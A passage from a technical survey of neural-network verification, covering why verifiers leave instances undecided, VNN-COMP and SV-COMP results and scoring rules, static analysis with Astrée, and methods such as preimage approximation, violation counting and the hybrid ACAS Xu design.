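| Neurify | 452 | 177 | 1,000 | 70 | 115 | 1,400 |
| nnenum | 0 | 746 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,400 |
| VeriNet | 697 | 4 | 0 | 59 | 200 | 1,400 |

The time limit caused 57% of the undecided runs on MNIST but fewer than 10% on CIFAR-10, where 71% of undecided runs ended in other errors, mostly related to the structure of the network. All five tools had such errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances, and a longer time limit would not have prevented them. Some of these errors may come from the framework König used to translate the networks into each tool's format, and the tools' standalone versions might avoid them.

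Such failures can have trivial causes. Neurify accepts only inputs with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST instances it left undecided involved networks whose input images have three. In the 2026 competition, a new tool called Agate could not read specifications containing a strict inequality. SobolBox, a falsifier, returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs because its method for choosing sample points cannot handle more.

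Giving a verifier more memory can replace memory failures with timeouts. nnenum ran out of memory on 746 MNIST instances. When König repeated the experiment with 30 gigabytes, ten times as much memory, no run exhausted it, but nnenum timed out on 667 of those instances and decided only the other 79.

A solver failure can also produce a wrong verdict instead of an unknown one. Brix and colleagues report that, on a benchmark where the organisers expected counterexamples, the commercial solver Gurobi classified some of Marabou's tasks as having no solution, which amounts to a proof.

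Tiny margins need a different remedy because the difficulty is rounding error. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 10⁻⁹ for h, but rounding may have shifted the result by 10⁻⁶, a careful tool cannot answer "proved". Further splitting brings the bound closer to the true minimum, but if that minimum is smaller than the rounding error, the tool will never reach a safe margin at this precision.

Counterexamples have the same problem. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

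### What the time limits allow

The proposer of a VNN-COMP benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and under the rules these limits may total at most six hours. In 2025, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu, had 186 instances with 116 seconds each, which is 24 seconds short of six hours. SafeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, had 1,080 instances with 20 seconds each, which is exactly six hours. These limits follow from the six-hour budget and the number of instances, so they are little help in deciding how long an engineer should be willing to wait.

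Later tools can routinely solve tasks that earlier tools could not. The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each decided all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. nnenum did this without a graphics processor, though on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores.

The 2025 regular track contained 2,699 instances in 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues' per-benchmark counts. The table shows how many instances each tool left without a verdict. Not every tool produced results on every benchmark, so the last column covers only the benchmarks where that tool did.

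| Tool | Benchmarks with results | Instances with a verdict | Undecided, of all 2,699 | Undecided, in benchmarks with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 2,575 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 2,442 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| PyRAT | 15 | 2,092 | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| CORA | 14 | 1,874 | 30.6% | 24.6% |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,596 | 40.9% | 26.3% |
| SobolBox | 9 | 1,494 | 44.6% | 14.5% |
| NNV | 15 | 1,101 | 59.2% | 58.4% |

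Some of the verdicts are wrong. Most of these come from SobolBox, which may return "proved" when its sampling finds no violation, so its low figure in the last column doesn't show that it is a strong verifier. For large networks, NNV can also fall back on a statistical method that offers only a probabilistic guarantee.

SafeNLP lowers the overall shares of undecided instances, because it supplies 40% of all instances and its networks are tiny. Without it, the share that α,β-CROWN left undecided rises from 4.6% to 7.7%, and PyRAT's from 22.5% to 31.2%. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided came from four image benchmarks.

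### Network size and difficulty

The next table compares the two tools on individual benchmarks, ordered roughly by network size. ViT and VGG-16 were in the competition's extended track, so the 2,699 instances don't include theirs.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Undecided by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 0% | 9.4% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0% | 0.5% |
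| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 37.5% | 58.5% |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 35.5% | 57.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0% | 22.2% |

Small networks with few inputs are mostly easy to verify, but beyond that, size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN had no trouble with VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but left more than a third of the instances undecided for the ViT networks, which have about two thousand times fewer parameters. ViTs (vision transformers) use products and other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The VGG-16 questions are also less demanding, since some allow only a single pixel to change.

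The share of undecided instances also depends on how the instances were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team built the ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and removed images that a plain CROWN-style bound could already verify. From ViT, it also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. The undecided shares would be lower for images picked at random.

The way a network is written can also affect whether a verifier reaches a verdict. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen created a benchmark called ReluSplitter by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units. α,β-CROWN left 22% of the benchmark's instances undecided and PyRAT left 65%, although the rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit. The published totals also include the original networks, so they don't show how much difficulty the rewriting added.

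### The 2026 competition

In 2026, the regular track grew to 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Time limits averaged 141 seconds per instance, with benchmark averages ranging from 20 seconds for SafeNLP to 20 minutes for VGG-16. Two benchmarks exceeded the six-hour rule, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by vibecheck, a newcomer that developers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

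One of the new benchmarks came from a larger experiment on timeouts. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent certified training methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, or about 5%. The timeout rate was 1.3% for two networks trained for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but 6.6% and 14.3% for two trained at 2/255. So certified training does not remove the need for search.

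Timeouts can also obscure which of the last two networks is more robust. α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 66.0% of images for the standard-width network and 60.3% for a wider version. If all the images that timed out are in fact robust, the true shares are 72.6% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though α,β-CROWN proved robustness on fewer images for it.

### Different tools decide different instances

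One verifier may easily decide an instance that another leaves undecided. Between them, König's five slower tools decided 1,913 MNIST instances. VeriNet decided the most, 1,799. BaBSB decided the fewest, 358, but was the only tool to decide 23 of them, compared with 16 for VeriNet. On CIFAR-10, Neurify decided 915 instances, including 119 that none of the other four tools decided.

Splitting the available time between two tools can therefore be better than giving it all to one. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together decided 1,817 MNIST instances, slightly more than VeriNet alone decided in an hour. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet and Neurify together decided 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. The pairs used no more processor time than the single tools.

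Counting only the instances that no other tool can decide may undervalue a tool. Among the three verifiers that use graphics processors, α,β-CROWN decided the most MNIST instances, 2,247, but at least one of the other two could also decide each of these. König therefore also computed each tool's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the number of newly decided instances a tool contributes when tools are added to a collection one at a time, averaged over every possible order. α,β-CROWN had the highest value, 966 instances, just ahead of MN-BaB with 903.

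The best tool can also depend on the radius. On MNIST, Marabou lagged well behind VeriNet and nnenum at small radii but matched or overtook most of the other tools at large ones. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it decided 784 instances that none of the other four tools could, almost twice as many as VeriNet alone decided.

Some of this variety may come from König's use of default settings, but it persists when competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks. In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each decided many instances that the other did not.

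## How false alarms and undecided results are reported and scored

A program analyser prints an alarm at every place in the code where it could not rule out an error, while a network verifier prints "unknown" for the whole instance. Both results mean that the tool failed to find a proof, but readers tend to treat an alarm as a sign of an error and an "unknown" as no evidence either way.

### Alarms and candidate counterexamples

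A static analyser examines a program without running it. For each line, a sound analyser computes a set that includes every value the variables can take, much as a relaxation does for a network. Suppose it computes that d lies between −1 and 5 on a line that divides by d. That range includes zero, so the analyser prints an alarm. If d is actually never below 2, the alarm is false. If a sound analyser prints no alarms, it has proved the program free of the errors it checks for.

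Even a precise analyser can print too many alarms to be useful. If a program contains 50,000 operations that might fail and the analyser proves 99% of them safe, engineers still have 500 alarms to examine by hand.

Network verifiers get similar warnings but check them before reporting anything. When a bound is too weak to prove the property, the relaxation often supplies a candidate counterexample, which is the input where it predicts the worst output. The relaxation also gives a value for every hidden unit, but the verifier keeps only the input, checks that it lies in the allowed set C, and runs the real network on it. If the output breaks the property, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the candidate is spurious, and the verifier discards it.

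For the three-unit network f and the property "f is below 1.5", the triangle relaxation's candidate counterexample, x = 0, is spurious. The relaxation's values for the first and third hidden units differ from the real ones, and a verifier can use this to decide where to split. Splitting on the first unit, ReLU(x + 1), divides the input range at x = −1. f is zero to the left of this point, and to the right the first unit is always active, which lowers the triangle bound from 2 to 4/3. Both values are below 1.5, so the property is proved.

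Because of this check, a "violated" verdict comes with evidence, and the tool reports anything it cannot settle as "unknown". An "unknown" verdict gives an engineer little information, whereas an alarm identifies a line of code where they can start looking.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control software

In November 2003, the analyser Astrée checked the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a 132,000-line C program, and reported no alarms. The run took 80 minutes on a desktop computer. The absence of alarms proved that the program had no run-time errors of the kinds Astrée checks for, such as divisions by zero, overflows and array indices out of range.

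Patrick Cousot's group in Paris started with about 1,200 false alarms, which a simpler analyser had given on a program of this family. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes how the group traced alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost precision, then added a more exact description of the values involved. This reduced the count to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

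Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, show why such additions were necessary. Suppose a filter computes xₙ = 1.5xₙ₋₁ − 0.7xₙ₋₂ + tₙ, where each input tₙ lies between −1 and 1. Interval analysis ignores the link between successive values, so its bound on the size of x follows mₙ = 1.5mₙ₋₁ + 0.7mₙ₋₂ + 1. This bound almost doubles at every step and exceeds the largest single-precision number after about 140 steps, so the analyser warns of an overflow.

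The real filter is stable. If x is the newest value and y the one before it, then without any input, each step multiplies q = x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² by exactly 0.7. The square root of q behaves like a length, and an input adds at most 1 to it. If the filter starts at zero, √q therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − √0.7), or about 6.1, which keeps x between −14 and 14. Astrée has a component that tracks elliptical bounds of this kind, allowing for rounding, and it removes the alarm. Other components track sums and differences of pairs of variables, or the links between true/false flags and numbers.

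Astrée reached zero alarms on a narrow family of programs. A code generator had produced most of the software from block diagrams, so the same patterns recurred, and the programs used neither recursion nor dynamic memory allocation. Cousot's group adapted the analyser to these programs, and it can still report many false alarms on other code. In certified training, by contrast, developers train the network to suit the verifier.

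### Soundiness and the Ockham criteria

An easier way to reduce false alarms is to skip the parts of a program that cause them. Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues discussed this practice in their manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015). Every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of deliberately left something out. In Java, for example, a program can build the name of a method while it runs and then call it. A fully sound analyser might have to assume that the call could reach almost any method, which would make its results too vague to use.

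The manifesto accepts such shortcuts but objects to hiding them. Papers often mentioned the omissions only in passing or not at all, so readers could not tell what a supposedly sound analysis covered. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately leaves out certain features that specialists know are difficult. It asks researchers to state what they left out and to study how much the omissions matter.

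The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set a stricter test, the Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria. Under these criteria, a finding is a definite statement that a particular place in the code has a given weakness or is free of it. A tool's makers must claim that its findings are always correct, and a single incorrect finding disqualifies it. The tool must also produce findings for most of a program, but it may leave the rest undecided.

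Few tools have been entered. Frama-C was the only entry in the first round, which NIST reported in 2016, and it passed. Astrée and Frama-C both passed the second, reported in 2020. The main test material was Juliet, a large collection of small artificial programs with known bugs. Passing means that NIST found no errors in a tool's findings on those programs, which is good evidence of soundness but not proof.

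Some developers of network verifiers disclose that their methods are unsound. In Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 network verification competition, the SobolBox entry describes the tool's "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", which is the kind of statement the manifesto asks for. But the results tables list SobolBox's 204 "unsat" answers in the same column as other tools' proofs.

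### Certified accuracy as one end of a range

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Suppose a verifier proves the network robust on 620 of 1,000 test images, finds counterexamples for 250 and leaves 130 unknown. The 250 include any misclassified images, because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample. Robust accuracy, the share of images on which the network really is robust, is then between 62% and 75%. It would be 75% if all 130 unknown images were robust.

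A paper that reports only the 62% doesn't show how many of the other 380 images are undecided and how many have counterexamples. The figure would be the same if the verifier had found counterexamples for all 380. A paper that reports only the 75%, usually called accuracy under attack, counts 130 images as robust without proof, and a stronger attack might lower that figure.

The width of the range depends on the tools as well as the network. The experiments by Salman and colleagues on one MNIST network, trained on attacked images, give these ranges:

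| Method for the lower end | Certified accuracy | Upper end, from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast bound | 28.66% | 83.75% |
| Best triangle bound | 38.41% | 83.75% |
| Exact solver, with a time limit | 65.63% | 83.75% |

A paper reporting only certified accuracy could have given any of the three figures in the middle column for the same network. For the network trained on bounds, the exact solver and the attack both gave 85.55%, so a single number is enough.

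Ranking two networks by their lower ends can also put them in the wrong order, as the timeouts on the two CIFAR-10 networks trained at a radius of 2/255 showed. Publishing the counts of proved, violated and unknown images lets readers see this.

The range also describes only the images tested. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, the usual 95% margin widens the range by about three percentage points at each end, to roughly 59% to 78% for new images of the same kind. More computing time can shrink the 13-point gap due to unknown verdicts but not the sampling margin, which shrinks only if more images are tested.

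### What VNN-COMP's scoring rewards

VNN-COMP kept its point values in 2026. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points and an incorrect result costs 150. An "unknown", a timeout or an error scores 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, and a tool that guessed by tossing a coin would lose 70 points per instance on average.

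Results from 2026 fall on both sides of the threshold:

| Tool and benchmark | Correct | Penalties | Share correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, SafeNLP | 841 | 54 | 94.0% | 310 |
| NeuralSAT, SafeNLP | 963 | 86 | 91.8% | −3,270 |
| SobolBox, cGAN | 19 | 2 | 90.5% | −110 |
| SobolBox, LinearizeNN | 60 | 0 | 100% | 600 |
| α,β-CROWN, SoundnessBench | 59 | 1 | 98.3% | 440 |
| vibecheck, SoundnessBench | 53 | 0 | 100% | 530 |

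On SoundnessBench, vibecheck left seven instances undecided and finished ahead of α,β-CROWN, which answered all 60 but got one wrong. The scoring therefore favours caution, but the rules do not require soundness. SobolBox earned full marks on LinearizeNN, as did complete verifiers, although 59 of its 60 answers were "proved" verdicts based on sampling and optimisation.

The ratio of 15 to 1 is a convention. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points and a right one gains G, answering raises the expected score when the probability p of being right is above L/(L + G). If a wrong proof does 10,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, an engineer would need more than 99.99% confidence.

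Converting points to rankings weakens the penalty for wrong answers. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get scores in proportion, but a negative total counts as 0. A tool that would otherwise score 0 on a benchmark can therefore guess without risk to its score. A tool with 100 points and one answer left to give can gain 10 points or lose 100, so the answer needs only a 91% chance of being correct to be worth giving. NeuralSAT scored 0 on SafeNLP with −3,270 points, and a hundred more mistakes there would not have lowered its score.

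A tool can receive penalties for errors outside its reasoning. Agate received 955 penalties in 2026 and finished last with a score of 0. Its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them for output.

### Who decides which answer is correct

The organisers of VNN-COMP generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A wrong "proved" is therefore penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample, and otherwise earns 10 points.

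A tool needs less confidence to answer "proved" when a wrong answer can go undetected. If tools find counterexamples for a share s of the false properties, answering "proved" raises a tool's expected score as long as the probability that the property is false is below 6.25%/s. If they find counterexamples for half of the false properties, 87.5% confidence is enough. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth on benchmarks that have them.

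Rounding makes it harder to say what a valid counterexample is. In 2025, some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 2 to 20 for CORA. For every tool, all the additional penalties were for "proved" verdicts, because each input that newly counts as a counterexample can turn another tool's proof into an error. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the only change in the ranking was that fifth and sixth place swapped.

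For 2026, the organisers separated scoring a counterexample from using it to refute other tools' proofs. The input must lie exactly within C, and the network is run on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. A counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property exactly or within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but only an exact violation can refute a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same instance without either losing points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run is itself subject to rounding.

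### Scoring in software verification

SV-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers of C and Java programs, uses different numbers with nearly the same effect. The rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* give these points:

| Answer | If correct | If wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (property holds) | +2 | −32 | 32/34 = 94.1% |
| False (property violated) | +1 | −16 | 16/17 = 94.1% |
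| Unknown, crash or timeout | 0 | 0 | None |

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, by Beyer and Strejček, reports that the 2026 competition kept these values, which date from 2021. A correct "true" earns twice as many points as a correct "false" because the organisers expect proving correctness to be harder than finding errors. A wrong "true" also loses twice as many points as a wrong "false", so both answers need the same confidence. If a tool's estimated probability that a program is correct is between 5.9% and 94.1%, "unknown" gives the highest expected score. The organisers set the penalties high so that one right answer could not make up for a wrong one and answering at random would give a negative total.

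SV-COMP differs more from VNN-COMP in how it checks answers. Each task comes with an expected result, so a verifier loses points for a wrong proof even if no other tool finds the bug. For many correct answers, the verifier earns points only if a separate program, called a validator, confirms its witness, a file of evidence that the verifier supplies. In 2026 a validator had 90 seconds of processor time for a claimed violation and five minutes for a claimed proof, down from 15 minutes the year before.

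The witness requirement makes "true" a riskier answer. If a validator confirms only half of a tool's correct proofs, a correct "true" earns an average of 1 point instead of 2, so answering "true" gains points on average only if the answer is more than about 97% likely to be correct. However, SV-COMP does not require witnesses for "true" in several categories, including those for programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, both of which are central to neural network code. VNN-COMP requires evidence only for "violated", though its organisers name proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal.

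Some competitions have no agreed penalty for wrong results. CHC-COMP compares solvers for constrained Horn clauses, a logical form into which many program verification tasks can be translated. After the 2025 edition, in which solvers disagreed on some benchmarks, an organiser wrote that the community still had to decide how to treat tools that give wrong results, and that those results should at least be marked prominently in the tables.

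## What engineers do with an undecided case

An engineer who gets an "unknown" verdict still has to decide whether and how to use the network. They can keep working on the original question, ask an easier one, change the network, or leave the case undecided and guard against it in operation.

| Response | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More time or another tool | Computation and setup work | The verdict may still be "unknown" |
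| Smaller input region | The proof covers fewer situations | Real inputs fall outside the region |
| Weaker property | The proof promises less | The property no longer rules out the harm |
| Retraining | New training, and new runs of every earlier proof | Lower accuracy, or failures in new places |
| Guarding the undecided part | A check and a fallback that run alongside the network | The fallback is wrong, or takes over more often than expected |

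### Another tool, an easier question or a new network

Some verifiers try several methods before returning "unknown". According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first computes a loose set that contains every possible output, then a tighter one, and finally tries an exact analysis. Engineers can do the same with several tools, but running tools until one returns "proved" increases the risk of a wrong proof. If five tools each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly proving the same false property, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 5%.

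Shrinking the input region often lets the verifier find a proof quickly. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a handwritten-digit network in which α,β-CROWN proved robustness at radius 0.026 in 3.4 seconds but returned "unknown" at radius 0.04 after 267 seconds. The smaller radius lets each pixel change by about 6 grey levels out of 255, and the larger one by about 10. If the camera's noise stays within six levels, the proof at the smaller radius is enough. But if the engineer chose 0.026 only because the verifier could handle it, the proof may not cover the images the network will receive.

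Engineers can also shrink the region by making assumptions about how people will operate the system. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks together with the aircraft's motion and finds cases where the system fails. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own velocity, a version that first rounds the aircraft's state to a grid is provably safe. That guarantee is useful only if something keeps the aircraft within the assumed velocities.

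Weakening the property carries a similar risk. For f, the three-unit example network, a verifier can easily prove "f is below 1.1", but that doesn't help if the equipment fails at 0.9. One of the standard ACAS Xu properties is that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest of the five scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The system follows the advice with the lowest score, so proving this property shows only that the network never ranks "clear of conflict" last in that situation. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked are not enough for certification, because nothing explicitly links them to the collision-avoidance standard.

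Retraining can make a network easier to verify, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It also changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply and the engineer has to redo them all.

### Dividing the region into parts

A verifier can also establish where a property holds, even if the property fails elsewhere. For example, f equals 1 − |x| near zero, so on the range from −2 to 2, the property "f is below 0.9" fails for x between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 5% of the range, and holds on the other 95%.

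Suppose the verifier cuts the range into sixteen boxes of width 0.25. The network's three kinks, at −1, 0 and 1, all fall on box edges, so no unit is unstable inside a box and linear bounds are exact. They prove the property on 14 boxes, or 87.5% of the range. The two boxes that touch zero remain. (Interval bounds prove only 13, because they give an upper bound of 1 on the box from 0.25 to 0.5, where the true maximum is 0.75.)

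A counterexample at x = 0 refutes the property for the whole range and for both remaining boxes, but doesn't show how much of each box is bad. To show that a box is violated throughout, the verifier has to prove the opposite property, "f is at least 0.9", on that box. A box is undecided in this sense if the verifier can prove neither. Halving the undecided boxes gives these shares:

| Width of the smallest boxes | Proved | Violated throughout | Undecided |
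|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.125 | 93.75% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 0.0625 | 93.75% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| 0.03125 | 93.75% | 4.69% | 1.56% |

The last row shows that the property holds on between 93.75% and 95.31% of the range.

With one input, only two boxes contain the boundary between good and bad inputs, however small the boxes become. With d inputs, the boundary is usually a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Halving the width of the boxes still roughly halves the undecided volume, but it multiplies the number of boxes on the boundary by about 2^(d−1). For an aircraft network with five inputs, each halving multiplies that number by about 16.

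Some tools, such as NNV with its exact analysis, can construct the full set of counterexamples for a network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) proves a collision-avoidance network safe in some scenarios and lists all the counterexample regions in others.

### Preimage approximation

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The property holds for exactly the inputs in the preimage of the acceptable outputs. Computing this preimage exactly takes too long for most networks, so tools compute either an under-approximation, which contains only inputs from the preimage, or an over-approximation, which contains the whole preimage and perhaps some inputs that violate the property.

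PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues' tool, gets these sets from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. An ordinary verifier reduces a linear bound to its worst value over a box, whereas PREMAP keeps the whole bound and finds the inputs where it proves the property. On the uncut range, the linear bound on f is (1 − 2λ)x + 2, where λ is the adjustable slope. Setting λ = ½ gives the best worst case but doesn't prove "f is below 0.9" for any input. Setting λ = 0 gives x + 2, which is below 0.9 for every x below −1.1 and so proves the property on 22.5% of the range. PREMAP therefore adjusts the slopes to enlarge the proved volume instead of improving the worst case.

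Splitting the range into two pieces at x = 0 gives the bounds ½(x + 2) on the left and 1 − ½x on the right. These prove the property wherever |x| is above 0.2, which is 90% of the range and more than was proved with the sixteen boxes.

Zhang and colleagues report coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. By this measure, the sixteen boxes cover 87.5/95, or 92.1%, because the denominator excludes the bad inputs. The table gives some of their results for under-approximations. PREMAP stops once it reaches a target coverage, which was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others.

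| Task | Pieces | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking-space choice, 2 inputs (average) | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance (average of 9 networks) | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Lunar lander control, largest region | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Handwritten digit, radius 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Handwritten digit, any change to an 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

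An exact method needed 53 minutes on average for the parking task and 106 minutes for vertical collision avoidance.

On the digit that α,β-CROWN left unknown at radius 0.04, PREMAP reported 100% coverage with two pieces after 3 seconds. Every input inside the pieces is provably good, but Zhang and colleagues estimate volumes by random sampling, so the 100% means only that no sampled input lay outside the pieces. If 10,000 samples all fall inside, the uncovered share is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A counterexample could still lie in that share, so the coverage figure alone is not enough to change the verdict from "unknown" to "proved".

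*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) added confidence intervals for these volumes. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. The paper's version of PREMAP, called PREMAP2, also handles convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and ran at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks.

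### Counting unsafe inputs

If inputs have a fixed number of decimal places, a region contains finitely many of them, so engineers can count the ones that violate the property. With x in steps of 0.01, f has 401 inputs between −2 and 2. Its value is 0.9 or more at 21 of them, a violation rate of 5.2%.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. It is also at least as hard as ordinary verification, because a count above zero means a counterexample exists. Their exact method uses a complete verifier to check each piece of the input region for bad inputs and for good ones, and halves the piece if it contains both. This took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, and with five inputs it did not finish within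 a day.

CountingProVe estimates the number of inputs that violate a property. It samples some violations, cuts the input region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, then multiplies that count by 2ˢ, where s is the number of cuts. The estimate is correct on average even when the cuts are uneven, because each violating input has a one-in-two chance of being kept at each cut.

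CountingProVe gets a lower bound by dividing the estimate by 2^β and taking the smallest result from t runs. Each run's result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The bound is too high only if all t results are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so this probability is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Counting the good inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

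Marzari and colleagues applied the method to the "clear of conflict" property described above, which fails for 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network took about four hours to analyze. The violation rate was between 2.35% and 5.22% for one network and between 0.45% and 5.01% for another. An ordinary verifier returns "violated" for both. They suggest using such rates to choose the safer of two networks, but these two intervals overlap too much to show which network is safer.

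### Why volume is not probability of use

Marzari and colleagues interpret the violation rate as the probability of a violation when every input in the region is equally likely. Real inputs are rarely spread so evenly. If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, f is at least 0.9 68% of the time, although the violating inputs make up only 5% of the range. The two undecided boxes cover 12.5% of the range but contain 98.8% of the probability. If the mean is instead 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, violations almost never happen.

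Volume is especially misleading for images. Increasing the radius around a 784-pixel image from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵². A tool could cover 99.99% of the larger region and still miss all of the smaller one, which contains the images closest to the original.

PREMAP2 lets users give each sample a weight w, so that likely or dangerous inputs count for more. The estimates can become unreliable if a few samples have most of the weight. Björklund and colleagues check for this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 20 of 2,000 samples share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 20.

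Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, measure each box of inputs by its probability from the start. They assume the inputs follow a normal distribution. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within the box's range for that input. Their method repeatedly picks the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points in it and uses them to place cuts near the boundary between good and bad inputs. CROWN then checks each new box.

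For nine ACAS Xu networks, this method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. For example, one network satisfied the property with a probability between 92.4% and 99.2%. A simpler method that always halved the longest side of a box did not finish within two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided probability ranged from 8% to 65%.

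These bounds are only as reliable as the assumed input distribution is accurate. A network that advises an aircraft changes where the aircraft flies, which affects the inputs the network receives. If an attacker can choose the input, even a tiny region of bad inputs matters.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu system

Damour and colleagues' hybrid design for ACAS Xu uses a neural network only where a verifier has proved that the network's advice is acceptable, and uses an extract from the system's original lookup tables everywhere else. The full tables, which the original system consults once a second, occupy about 4 gigabytes, and little memory of that size meets avionics requirements. Neural networks can approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes, according to Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, but they sometimes give different advice.

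The tables' grid divides the five inputs into about 36.8 million boxes, with a table entry at each corner. Damour and colleagues first fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes for the distance and two angles. A network passes in a box if all the advice it can give there appears at the box's corners. For 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice at every corner, so a network must give that advice to pass. In the others, it may give any advice found at a corner.

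DeepPoly checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly left unknown. The boxes that failed went into the safety net, which holds the table extract. In flight, a check module finds the box for the current situation and calls either the network or the safety net. The check module and the network receive the same measured values, so a sensor error cannot put the network's input in a failed box without the check module detecting it, though the advice may still be wrong for the aircraft's true position.

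Each failed box takes 24 bytes because it is stored as two corners, each with three four-byte coordinates. Damour and colleagues give a total of 974 kilobytes for the networks of Katz and colleagues, and about 4 kilobytes for each of their own two designs. These sizes imply about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13%, for the older networks and about 170, or less than 0.1%, for each of the newer designs.

Pagetti, a co-author of the design, later reported results for networks trained in different ways, including all five inputs:

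| Networks | Proved, speeds fixed | Time | Proved, all five inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 84% | 5 days | – | Over a year |
| Trained on attacked inputs | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
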